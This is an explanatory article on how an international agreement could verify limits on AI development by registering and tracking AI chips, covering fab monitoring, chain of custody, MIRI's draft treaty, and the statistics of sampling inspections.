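# Monitoring the world's AI chips under an international agreement, and detecting diverted or secret ones

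## What would be counted, and why an agreement would need the count

Monitoring AI chips is a proposed way to check whether states are keeping an agreement to limit AI development. Inspectors would count the specialised processors that train and run large AI systems, record where each one is, and investigate any that go missing, much as nuclear inspectors keep account of uranium and plutonium. No such agreement is in force, so most of the literature consists of designs for one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), one of the broader designs, examines how the US and Chinese governments could each check that the other was complying, assuming that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. Below, the verifier is the state or international body that does the checking, and the inspected state is the one whose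 declarations it checks.

### The chips, and why AI needs so many

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU) and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), are the data-centre processors that firms use to train or run large AI models. A large model is a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers by passing huge amounts of text or other data through them. Running the trained model to answer a question, called inference, takes the same kind of arithmetic but less of it. Most of that arithmetic is multiplication that can be done in parallel, which AI chips do in large volumes.

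One chip is still far too slow. If a training run takes C operations in all, each chip can do r operations a second at its peak and manages a fraction u of that in practice, and the developer is willing to wait T seconds, then the number of chips is

N = C / (r × u × T)

A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, and a fair guess is that it achieves 40% of that in training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take one H100 about 7,900 years, so finishing in a year would take about 7,900 chips, and finishing in ninety days about 32,000. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed, but still thousands. Google has not published how many chips it used to train its early Gemini models, but the outside estimates that Scher and Thiergart cite range from 12 to 19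 blocks of 4,096 TPUs each, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips.

Chips are easier to count than anything else that goes into an AI system. A chip can only be in one place at a time, only a handful of companies can make it, and a government can prevent someone from getting one. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that a thief can copy onto a drive and carry away, and a better training method may be a few pages of notes or an idea in somebody's head.

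Unlike plutonium, AI chips give off no radiation, and from a distance a rack of them looks like any other rack of computers. A verifier who loses track of a chip will therefore have trouble finding it again, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for hidden data centres. Counting buildings would also include many that are irrelevant. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, more than 80% of the industry's power went to work other than AI when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and some of the buildings hold classified government networks that any state would be reluctant to open to foreigners.

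### One chip's journey

An AI chip starts as a design. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and AMD, Google (with Broadcom), Amazon and China's Huawei design others. A design is only a set of files, so there are no chips to count yet.

The files go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on discs of silicon called wafers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading AI chips designed outside China, and the Chinese firm SMIC makes Huawei's. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. By Scher and Thiergart's count, fewer than twenty fabs produce cutting-edge AI chips, though that number could rise if chip making becomes cheaper and more widespread. Wafers leaving the fab are the earliest thing a verifier could count. Each has room for about sixty chips the size of an H100, but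 some of those chips will be defective. A wafer count therefore gives only a rough figure for working chips, because the share that are good varies and manufacturers guard it closely.

A packaging plant then mounts the bare processor beside stacks of fast memory and seals them into one unit. TSMC also does most of this work for AI chips, using memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The result is a working, tested part that can carry its own serial number, so this is the natural point to enter it in a chip register, a record of each AI chip's identity, owner and location that officials update as chips change owners, move or are scrapped.

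Contract manufacturers, chiefly the Taiwanese firms Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, then build the chips into servers. An H100 server usually holds eight chips, and some newer designs put 72 in a rack. Dell and Supermicro sell many of the servers under their own names. The biggest buyers are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, whose orders go straight to their own data centres. Other servers pass through distributors, resellers and smaller cloud companies, sometimes across several borders. A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held a chip at each of these steps. The record is easiest to keep at the start, where one company handles almost everything, and hardest after the servers leave the assembly plant.

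### Where to draw the line around "AI chip"

A treaty would have to define what it counts, and the nearest existing definition is in US export controls. Scher and Thiergart adopt this definition for simplicity. It is based on a chip's total performance, its performance density, and whether the seller markets it for data centres.

In the version that the US Commerce Department issued in October 2023, total performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, which is about 19 for the H100. The strictest controls covered any chip scoring 4,800 or more, and any chip designed or marketed for data centres that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.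 The density test was meant to stop buyers getting round the limit on total performance by using a larger number of small, efficient chips.

Manufacturers design chips to fall just below such thresholds. Nvidia's best gaming card of the time, the RTX 4090, scored a little over 5,000 and so came under the controls. Within months Nvidia was selling a slightly slower version in China that scored just below 4,800. The marketing test looks especially weak for a treaty because it depends on how a seller describes a product, and an inspected state that makes its own chips could describe them as it liked.

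If the line is set too high, a state could pool uncounted chips for a large training run. Setting it too low would bring in millions of gaming computers and raise privacy concerns for their owners. Scher and Thiergart take the pooling of consumer hardware seriously, because cryptocurrency miners have already done something like it, but they expect that informants or intelligence agencies would notice an attempt on the scale needed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks powerful AI built under present conditions would probably kill everyone, published an informal digest of their work. According to MIRI's *Summary*, most ordinary processors and non-data-centre GPUs are too weak to need monitoring for now, but states will have to revisit the line as training methods improve.

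### Two rules and what each would demand

How much a verifier must know depends on what the agreement forbids. Suppose first that it bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The formula above then gives the violation size, usually written M, which is the number of chips that would be enough for a serious breach. For H100s working for a year, M is about 7,900. If the inspected state has fewer than M chips in total, declared and undeclared, the count is enough, because those chips could not break the cap within the year. Any major AI power owns far more than M, so the verifier also needs evidence of what the chips are doing.

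Suppose instead that the agreement bans undeclared clusters, so that a state must declare any group of more than, say, 1,000 AI chips. The verifier can then ignore what the chips compute, because a hidden cluster is a breach even if it sits idle. But the verifier must be confident that the declaration is complete, which is harder to establish than whether the listed chips are where they should be.

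Both thresholds would change over time. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that training methods become about three times more efficient every year, so that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. A cap meant to limit AI capability, and not just the size of training runs, would have to fall at a similar pace, and M would fall with it. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites. A state that wanted 100,000 chips for a forbidden run could spread them over twenty sites of 5,000, and if this made the run 30% more expensive, a government could easily afford it. A rule that covered only giant data centres would miss all twenty sites. Scher and Thiergart leave open whether monitoring should begin at 1,000 chips, 10,000 or 100,000, and they expect the threshold to fall over time.

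### Location does not show use

A perfect register would still leave the training cap unverified. MIRI points out that most chips that can run a finished model can also train a new one, so checking serial numbers can't confirm an operator's claim to be doing only inference.

The proposals for closing this gap start from the count. A verifier who knows the number of chips also knows how many chip-hours the inspected state has available in a year. Data centres would log what they did with those hours, and the verifier would check a sample, for instance by re-running some of the logged work on computers that both sides trust. The aim is to show that the hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden run. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious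 effort. One scheme they describe would need special-purpose checking hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified facility for the sensitive computations. All of this depends on the count being complete, because logs from 50,000 declared chips prove little if another 50,000 are running somewhere else.

### How chips escape the count

A chip can end up outside the register by three routes, and each calls for a different kind of watching.

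A chip may never have been declared when it was made, because a state could run a secret fab or a known fab could report fewer chips than it produced. The defence is to monitor fabs and the machines they depend on. Scher and Thiergart think covert production could probably be prevented for years because the supply chain is so narrow.

A declared chip may be diverted, meaning that someone moves it from its declared place or route to an undeclared one. A server might disappear between the assembly plant and the customer, or be removed from a data centre after an inspection. Detecting this requires repeated checks on chips already in the register.

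A chip may also be missing from the register because its maker sold it before the register existed. This untracked older stock is the most immediate problem, because monitoring fabs won't reveal a chip that left one in 2023. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that millions of AI chips already existed and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. Finding them would depend on owners coming forward, manufacturers' sales records and intelligence work. As these chips age and newer ones outnumber them, they will make up a smaller share of the world's computing power.

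A state could combine these routes. If it hid 3,000 chips at the fab, diverted 3,000 more and did not report 3,000 old ones, it would hold 9,000 undeclared chips. That is above the M of 7,900 in the example, although each route alone would leave it well below.

### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no international agreement requires any state to declare its AI chips or let anyone else count them. The United States and China, the two states such an agreement would need most, have so far only held talks on AI, and the stated aims of those talks don't require either country to disclose where its chips are. Their first dialogue on AI took place in September during their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about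 AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. In a speech on 10 November, covered in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose was for the two countries to prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and alert each other to serious incidents.

The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not change this. Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi Jinping called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two men had agreed that humans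 must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue.

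Expectations for these talks were low from the start. Before the Shenzhen meeting, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quoted Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, who thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. The two governments also disagree most openly about chips. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times reported objections from China's foreign and commerce ministries. In a mutual count, each government would have to tell the other how many chips it has while they are in dispute over them.

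Some politicians want to go much further. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at the same summit that international frameworks for AI were overdue, Daily Sabah reported. U.S. Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. Congress could impose a pause on American laboratories without foreign inspectors, but extending it to China would take an agreement. MIRI, which wants one, argues that verification will be more secure if people work out now how to implement the most promising methods.

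## Design studies: following chips from the factory to the data centre

The published designs for a chip count start from the inference that if fabs declare every AI chip they make, and no declared chip can leave its location unnoticed, then few chips can be held secretly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) set out this inference in detail after reviewing how states have checked each other's compliance with nuclear treaties. The paper aimed to show that states could verify a chip count mostly with methods they had already accepted for nuclear treaties, but it did not recommend that they do so.

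Baker imagines a treaty with three duties. Every AI chip must have a unique identifier. Each state must tell an international organisation the locations of its AI chips and the machines that make them. Chips good enough for a data centre may be kept only at production sites, data centres, storage sites and plants that destroy old chips, except for a limited time in transit between them. Under this last duty, if inspectors find racks of these chips in an office basement, the owner is in breach whatever the chips were used for.

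No real system could guarantee that there are no secret chips, so the aim is to keep their total well below the violation size M. Because small losses add up, Baker notes that each check must catch smaller losses than the treaty as a whole could tolerate. He lists six ways for chips to go missing. If M is 7,900, as in the earlier example, and the tolerance is split equally among the six routes, the checks on each route would have to detect a loss of about 1,300 chips.

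### Six ways to lose chips

A fab could declare its machines honestly but under-report what they produce. To detect this, Baker proposes fitting the machines, or their power supply, with instruments that log how much the machines process. Inspectors would also compare the fab's purchases of materials with its reported output, and monitor every exit for unlisted chips.

A declared fab could also contain undeclared chip-making machines. Inspectors would look for them on site and compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, a practice nuclear inspectors call design information verification. They would also track sales of these machines and monitor what enters and leaves the fab.

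If the whole fab is secret, the verifier must start from evidence gathered outside it. A state's own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means, might show the construction. Records from the few companies that supply fabs might show unexplained shipments of machines or materials. A verifier with grounds for suspicion could then demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site whether or not anyone has declared it.

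Detecting the removal of chips from a data centre requires a different check. Inspectors draw a random sample of identifiers from the chip register and ask the operator to produce those chips. The next section covers how large the sample must be. An operator could claim that missing chips had left the day before, so Baker suggests a minimum period for which a site must keep chips before sending them on. Cameras would monitor the racks between visits.

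For chips lost in transit, he proposes cameras and satellite-positioning devices on the vehicles, and the same random sampling at the destination. If a chip is registered as having arrived but nobody can produce it, the loss must be recent, and the investigation can start with the last carrier.

Finally, an owner could report chips as destroyed but keep them. Inspectors could watch the destruction, helped by unattended cameras. Baker also mentions a cheaper alternative, a compulsory storage period long enough to make the chips obsolete before they are scrapped. This looks like the weakest check on his list because, although old chips are slower than new ones, the training methods that run on them keep improving. If those methods kept becoming three times more efficient every year, 1,000 chips stored for four years could then train a model that would have needed 81,000 of them at the start.

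A second effort backs up these six checks by looking for chips that have already reached a place where they should not be. For secret data centres, Baker lists satellites, monitoring of purchases of data-centre equipment, and challenge inspections. (There is dispute over how well anyone can find a hidden data centre, and the evidence is covered in a later section.) Extra chips could also sit unreported inside a declared data centre. To find those, inspectors reverse the sampling test. They count the chips in a room, read the identifiers on some of them and look for those identifiers in the register. They also need to guard the doors while they work, so that nobody can move chips from an unchecked room into one they have already checked.

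### The register and the chain of custody

All of these checks need a trustworthy list of chips and their owners. Shavit (2023) designed one, called a chip-owner directory, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Counting starts with the wafers at the fab, and if wafers or chips go missing on the way to the final owner, the last company to hold them must answer for them. When a finished chip reaches its final owner, the directory records the chip's identifier under that owner's name. Owners must report resales and damage, and an owner who reports that a large number of chips have burned or broken beyond recognition can expect an investigation.

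Shavit thinks a consortium of governments would have to run the directory, because every state must be able to trust it and no single verifier can follow chips across every border. He expects data-centre operators to do most of the work, since they buy most of the chips and already keep track of expensive equipment. Individuals who buy a few chips could be exempt, as long as their share of the total stays small.

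Chips are hardest to track at the packaging plant, because defective ones are removed from the count there. Suppose a plant receives 1,000 wafers with room for 60,000 chips and reports 48,000 working ones. The other 12,000 may all be defective, or some may be working chips that someone set aside. The verifier can't tell unless it also counts the rejects and sees them destroyed.

Physical safeguards help keep a count of chips reliable between inspections. An identifier printed on a chip's lid is easy to copy, so Shavit wants one built into the chip that nobody can alter. A later section covers trials of remote checks of chips' identities. Inspectors can also count the chips in a crate and close it with a numbered seal that shows damage if anyone opens it. On the next visit, they need to check only the seal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked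 about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker. Seals suit chips in storage or on a lorry better than chips in use, since technicians have to open servers to repair them. A working data centre would have to rely more on cameras and guarded exits.

The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for guarding factory exits. For thirteen years, inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile plants and weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a model for chip factories. Chips would be harder to guard than missiles because an AI chip fits in a coat pocket, so guards at a fab would have to check people and parcels as well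 as lorries. A standard carrier box holds 25 wafers, with room for about 1,500 chips the size of an H100. Those chips would still need packaging and memory before anyone could use them, but one box could hold more than the 1,300 chips that a verifier might be willing to lose.

### Would the layers fail together?

Baker claims that his system has at least five layers of defence against any serious attempt to hold and use many AI chips in undeclared places. He counts at least two checks on each way of getting chips to a secret place, at least two more on each way of keeping and using them there, and a fifth layer in the people who might talk.

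The number is reliable only to the extent that the layers are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five had an even chance of catching a given scheme. If they worked independently, the scheme would get past all of them one time in 32. In the case of the secret fab, satellites might spot the fab and later the secret data centre, supplier records might reveal the purchases for each, and informants are the fifth layer. A state that has learned to hide a building from satellites, or to buy equipment through front companies, may well succeed at both sites. If so, there are only three independent kinds of evidence, and the scheme gets through one time in eight. Challenge inspections would not add a separate chance, because inspectors go only to sites that another layer has already identified.

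Evidence of diversion from a data centre comes from a better mix of sources: sampling, cameras, satellites, purchase records and informants. Few tricks would defeat them all. But sampling and cameras both depend on access that the inspected state controls, so the state could disable both at once by refusing access. Refusing would also give it away, which limits the value of doing so for a state that wants to cheat in secret.

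Baker rates only four of his checks as highly reliable, meaning at least a 90% chance of detecting an attempted violation: the instruments on the machines, the combined search for undeclared machines, the sampling inspections, and the waiting period before destruction. These ratings are his own judgement, because nobody has tried the checks on chips.

A later and more cautious paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), points out that a cheating state needs to get past only one set of checks and will choose the set least likely to catch it. The system's overall chance of detecting a violation is then about the same as that of its weakest set of checks. By this reasoning, more cameras in data centres add nothing if a state can take wafers out of a fab. The paper also argues that people strengthen the other layers, because defeating a technical check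 takes engineers, managers and guards, any of whom may talk. To indicate how many people large AI projects involve, it counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. However, those lists mostly name people who built the models, and moving some crates of chips would take far fewer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect automation to reduce the numbers.

Baker's original argument also has a flaw that adding more layers would not fix. Baker reasons that any chip in an undeclared place must either have come from secret production or have left a declared place at some point. A chip sold in 2022 whose owner never declares it did neither. The two layers that monitor production and movement would not detect this chip, so at most three of the five layers could.

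### What the later designs change

Most later designs keep the register and sampling but differ in how much they rely on new hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-technology version that states could start soon. States would report their data centres, and inspectors would check a random sample of the listed chips. Cameras and perimeter controls would follow if visits alone proved too infrequent. Scher and Thiergart rate the register as highly feasible within a year. Their other version would add secure processors that report a chip's location. They think developers might need one to two years to produce a device that fits beside existing chips, and manufacturers another year to make and fit enough of them. Somebody would have to find the existing chips before fitting the devices, so the devices could not replace the first inventory.

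Harack and colleagues concentrate on how declared chips are used, while the six-layer proposal from Baker and colleagues also covers where chips are. Its layers are security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The traffic taps and power sensors can't monitor chips outside declared data centres. For those chips, the proposal relies on random checks of the chain of custody from manufacture to destruction, or on tamper-resistant chips and servers that block forbidden work.

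Chips that work only with permission are an attractive option because they would be useless to a secret project. But Baker and colleagues admit that this option is only partly independent of the count, because the verifier must still watch the fabs that make such chips and find the older clusters that lack the feature. They also doubt that the security features in present chips would stop a determined state. They say little about existing chips, beyond calling them a challenge and suggesting that inspectors might verify many of their locations and owners after the fact.

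### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI followed its designs with a draft treaty in November 2025. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the cap in the earlier example, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty, and a new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections.

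Article II sets the threshold for monitoring at a "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips whose combined computing capacity or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are physically together, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to do a job together. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are not a covered cluster, because they have exactly 16 chips, but adding a third would make them one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so almost no hobbyists would reach the threshold, but a great many companies and university departments would.

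The threshold is low because the training cap is low. The draft estimates that 16 H100s doing arithmetic on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, so 32 could break the cap in a year. The slower assumptions in the earlier example give an M of about 80. Either way, the verifier has to worry about dozens of chips, whereas breaking a cap of 10^26 would take thousands.

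Owners of covered clusters would have to keep them in declared sites open to inspection. Under Article V, each state must submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register must list the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. States must give the Technical Body 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the move must wait for the Body's approval. Broken chips count as working ones until officials have certified their destruction. This rule would address the diversion of chips falsely reported as scrapped and, if states applied it at packaging plants, the diversion of rejected chips too.

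Article VI binds states, which then impose its duties on chip makers. Monitoring begins with fabrication and extends to memory, testing, packaging and server assembly. A plant that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips until they can. All sales of AI chips and the machines that make them need authorisation. Within the coalition, chip sales are approved by default, but machine sales need the agreement of both the United States and China. Sales of either to countries outside the coalition are refused by default. The United States and China could also cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year, to stop a state from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

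The text is still unclear in places that matter for counting chips. It leaves the definition of an AI chip factory, and the methods for monitoring one, to an annex that nobody has written. Article VI would track every new AI chip until it reaches a declared cluster. But Article V allows groups of 16 or fewer chips to stay outside declared sites, and states need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor their sale. A buyer of eight chips could not tell from these articles whether the chips must go into a declared site.

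### Chips sold before the register existed

The first inventory has to identify who holds the chips that manufacturers have already sold. Scher and colleagues would begin with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could exceed the cap soonest.

| Clusters larger than | Under monitoring by | Main means of finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Day 1 | Owners' reports, satellites and aircraft, inspectors sent to known sites |
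| 1,000 H100s | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews with builders and maintenance staff, site visits |
| 100 H100s | Day 100 | Wider checks of sales records, including start-ups and research groups |
| 16 H100s | Year 2 | Continued police and intelligence work |

The timetable does not quite match the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to locate and register all covered clusters. Perhaps owners would report everything by about day 100, and officials would spend the rest of the two years finding those who had not, but it is unclear which deadline states would be agreeing to.

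The method is to compare lists that different people have reasons to keep. Owners declare what they have, chip makers and server companies hand over several years of sales records, and inspectors count what is on site. Suppose a server company's records show 400 eight-chip servers going to a cloud firm, and the firm declares 300. The firm must then explain 800 missing chips. If it sold them, the buyer's records should show the purchase. Investigators can follow the chips from buyer to buyer in this way until they reach a sale that nobody recorded. The draft suggests that governments could improve the lists by paying for compliance. They could buy chips outright, offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored sites, and buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret.

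Foreign governments would want to check the inspected state's claims for themselves. The draft would give them samples of the sales data, let them accompany local officials on site visits and during transfers, and allow them to investigate buildings with unusually high power use. It also advises states to gather intelligence on each other's data centres before the agreement takes effect. Otherwise, a state could hide some chips during the negotiations and register only the rest.

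Some chips would stay outside the inventory even if it went well. Groups of 16 or fewer are exempt, and five groups of 16 would reach the M of 80 if someone combined them in breach of the treaty. States that refuse to join would keep the chips they already have. Smuggled chips have no reliable paper trail, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is more than twelve times the M of 7,900 under the looser cap. Scher and colleagues also concede that sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 are, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

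Shavit accepted that governments might never locate some of the hundreds of thousands of chips on the market by 2023. He treated these chips as setting a minimum size of training run that his system could detect, and expected them to matter less as newer chips improved. MIRI's draft rejects that expectation because it holds that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Under a fixed cap on training, the draft's view is more convincing, since 100,000 hidden chips can do the same amount of arithmetic however many new ones the rest of the world buys. Hidden chips do wear out, but they would remain a problem for years under an agreement that starts soon.

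### Secrecy, sovereignty and cost

An inspected state would have to give foreigners a list of its data centres, which could also serve as a list of targets. Baker replies that states have accepted riskier disclosures. Nearly all of them disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. These precedents show that rivals can agree to disclosure, but the worry is harder to dismiss because MIRI's draft lists this vulnerability among the advantages of gathering chips into declared sites, where other states could disable them more easily if their owner broke the agreement.

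Inspectors might also see trained models, customer data or business secrets. Counting chips is less intrusive than checking what they compute, because an inspector can read a chip's identifier without reading its memory. Baker and colleagues therefore consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use. They would have the host's staff accompany inspectors throughout a visit, as in nuclear inspections. Secrets are harder to protect at fabs, where logs of a machine's output, combined with a count of good chips, would reveal the share of chips that work, a figure manufacturers guard. Baker's reassurances about secrecy mainly concern chip users, and he acknowledges that inspecting chip-making machines directly might raise stronger concerns.

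Military and intelligence agencies may not want any inspectors at all. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and less foreign access at sensitive sites, though they recognise that other states might find this unfair. These sites would also be an obvious place for a government to hide chips. Their draft also gives the United States and China a veto over the Technical Body's decisions. Under Article III, the council on which both sit must approve challenge inspections, and any proactive decision requires consensus. Read by itself, this wording would let either country block inspections of its own suspected sites.

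Taiwan presents a sovereignty problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims the island as its territory. The draft points to a working precedent in nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets IAEA inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. It is unclear whether Beijing would accept a similar arrangement for chipmaking, the island's most valuable industry.

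Baker addresses the objection that inspections would cost too much, concluding that inspecting AI chips would cost less than nuclear inspection or roughly the same, by which he means up to ten times as much. He notes that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while estimates of the number of large data centres in the world ranged from 100 to 1,000, only some of them with advanced AI chips. Inspectors could visit each of 1,000 sites almost three times a year without exceeding the IAEA's total. He also estimates that nuclear inspections cost the world about 0.002% of its output in lost production, assuming that each power plant loses two days a year. His conclusion about cost assumes that the treaty concerns only very large AI projects. MIRI's threshold of 16 chips would bring in far more sites than Baker assumed, which is one reason the draft would move small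 clusters into shared buildings.

New hardware could cost much more than inspectors. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s with more secure chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion, which is a strong argument for starting with people, seals and cameras. Baker's history also supports this approach. Nuclear inspectors began with research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. He acknowledges that governments may accept less expense for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, because most currently treat AI as a lower priority.

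## Sampling calculations: how many chips inspectors must check

In a sampling inspection, the verifier picks chips at random from the register and the operator must produce them. The verifier can tell whether many chips have gone missing by checking only a small share of them. How many it must check depends mainly on how large a loss is tolerable under the agreement.

### The sample size

Let N be the number of chips in the register, and suppose that M of them, enough for a serious breach, are gone. One random draw picks a missing chip with probability M/N, so it picks a chip that is still in place with probability 1 − M/N. If the verifier makes n draws, the probability that every one of them picks a chip still in place is (1 − M/N)^n, and in that case the verifier notices nothing. To have a chance p of finding at least one missing chip, the verifier must make enough draws to bring that probability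 down to 1 − p. Solving for n gives

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Suppose a register lists 10 million chips and the verifier wants a 90% chance of detecting that some are missing. It needs about 230 checks if 100,000 chips are missing, about 2,300 if 10,000 are missing, and about 23,000 if 1,000 are missing. When the number of missing chips (M) is a small part of the number registered (N), the required number of checks is close to 2.3 × N/M. For a 99% chance the multiplier is 4.6, which only doubles the work. Detecting a loss one-tenth the size takes ten times as many checks.

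The number of chips inspectors must check depends mainly on the share that is missing. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from a Washington think tank, applied the same formula to a stock of 1 million exported chips with 10,000 missing and got 229 checks. This is essentially the same as the number for 100,000 missing out of 10 million, because 1% of the chips are missing in both cases.

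The formula assumes that each chip returns to the pool after inspectors check it. Baker notes that this makes the answer slightly too high. The difference is noticeable only in small stocks. With 10 chips missing out of 1,000, the formula gives 230 checks, but 205 would be enough.

With the values of M from earlier sections, the number of checks depends heavily on the rule being enforced. In a stock of 10 million chips, inspectors need about 2,900 checks to catch the loss of 7,900, which is enough to break a cap of 10^26 operations in a year. If losses through each of Baker's six routes must stay below about 1,300 chips, they need 17,700 checks. Under the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, M is about 80, and they would need 288,000 checks.

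### What a result means

The 90% is the chance that inspectors discover that a chip is missing if M chips are gone. The chance that M chips are gone despite a clean inspection is a different figure, because it also depends on how suspicious the verifier was beforehand. A verifier who thought it as likely as not that 10,000 chips were gone should lower that probability to about 9% after 2,300 checks with nothing missing. One who started at 10% should end up at about 1%. For deterrence, the 90% is the right figure, since a state planning the diversion must expect inspectors to find a gap nine times in ten.

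A single missing chip is also weak evidence of how many others are gone. If inspectors check 2,300 chips and find one missing, the best guess is that about 4,300 are missing from the whole stock of 10 million, but the true number could plausibly be from about 100 to 24,000. Some chips will also be missing for innocent reasons, which the next section covers. A missing chip is therefore a reason to look more closely at its owner. CNAS suggests also investigating the chip's previous owners, and possibly stopping the current one from buying more.

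### Producing the chips

Inspectors can visit data centres or have chips sent to them. Visits are harder to fool, but inspectors have a reason to save money by checking many chips on each trip, and the draws are then no longer independent. Suppose the 10 million chips are split equally among 100 data centres, and all 10,000 missing chips came from one of them. If inspectors pick ten sites at random and check 230 chips at each, they will have made 2,300 checks but will have only a 10% chance of visiting the site with the missing chips. To have a 90% chance of detecting the loss, they must draw the 2,300 chips from the whole register, which would send them to all 100 sites.

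CNAS prefers to have owners mail in the chips. Every two weeks, the US Commerce Department would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to one of about thirty regional trade offices. Checking one chip in 2,000 each year would give a 90% chance of noticing a loss of 10,000 chips within any six months. CNAS estimated the cost at about $10.9 million a year for 500 checks and $11.8 million for 5,000. The costs are close because most of the money would pay for staff needed either way.

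In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) revived the idea with a deadline of 24 to 48 hours. They argue that it would hardly disturb data centres, which already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year, or nine in every 2,000. CNAS's scheme would add one more per 2,000 each year. The authorities could also lend owners a spare while the chip is away.

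Both schemes are for export controls, where officials want to know whether a chip has left the country. A treaty verifier would often need to know whether a chip has left its declared building, and a two-day deadline is a poor test of that. If a state kept 10,000 diverted chips at a secret site a few hours' drive away, a round of 2,300 draws would pick only two or three of them, and the state could fetch those and post them on time. To detect diversion within a country, a treaty should require the operator to show the chip in its rack while an inspector waits.

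CNAS also proposes checking trusted cloud companies less often and risky buyers more often. This makes sense for catching smugglers, but a government can order a trusted company to hand over its chips. When the suspect is a government, lighter checks on the largest companies could leave the biggest stocks of chips least protected.

### Slow siphoning

A state might divert a few chips at a time, hoping that each loss is too small for one round of checks to detect. If 1,000 of 10 million chips are missing, a round of 2,300 checks has only about a 21% chance of detecting the loss. But the chips stay missing, so later rounds can detect it too. If the verifier draws a fresh sample every month, the chance that all twelve rounds in a year miss is 0.79¹², or about 6%, which leaves about a 94% chance of detection.

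That calculation assumes all 1,000 chips leave before the first round. If the state removes them evenly over the year, about 83 a month, fewer chips are missing in the early rounds, and the chance of detection by the twelfth round is about 78%. Four more months would bring it above 90%. A state that took 1,000 chips every month would probably be detected much sooner, with a 90% chance by the fourth round, when 4,000 chips would be gone.

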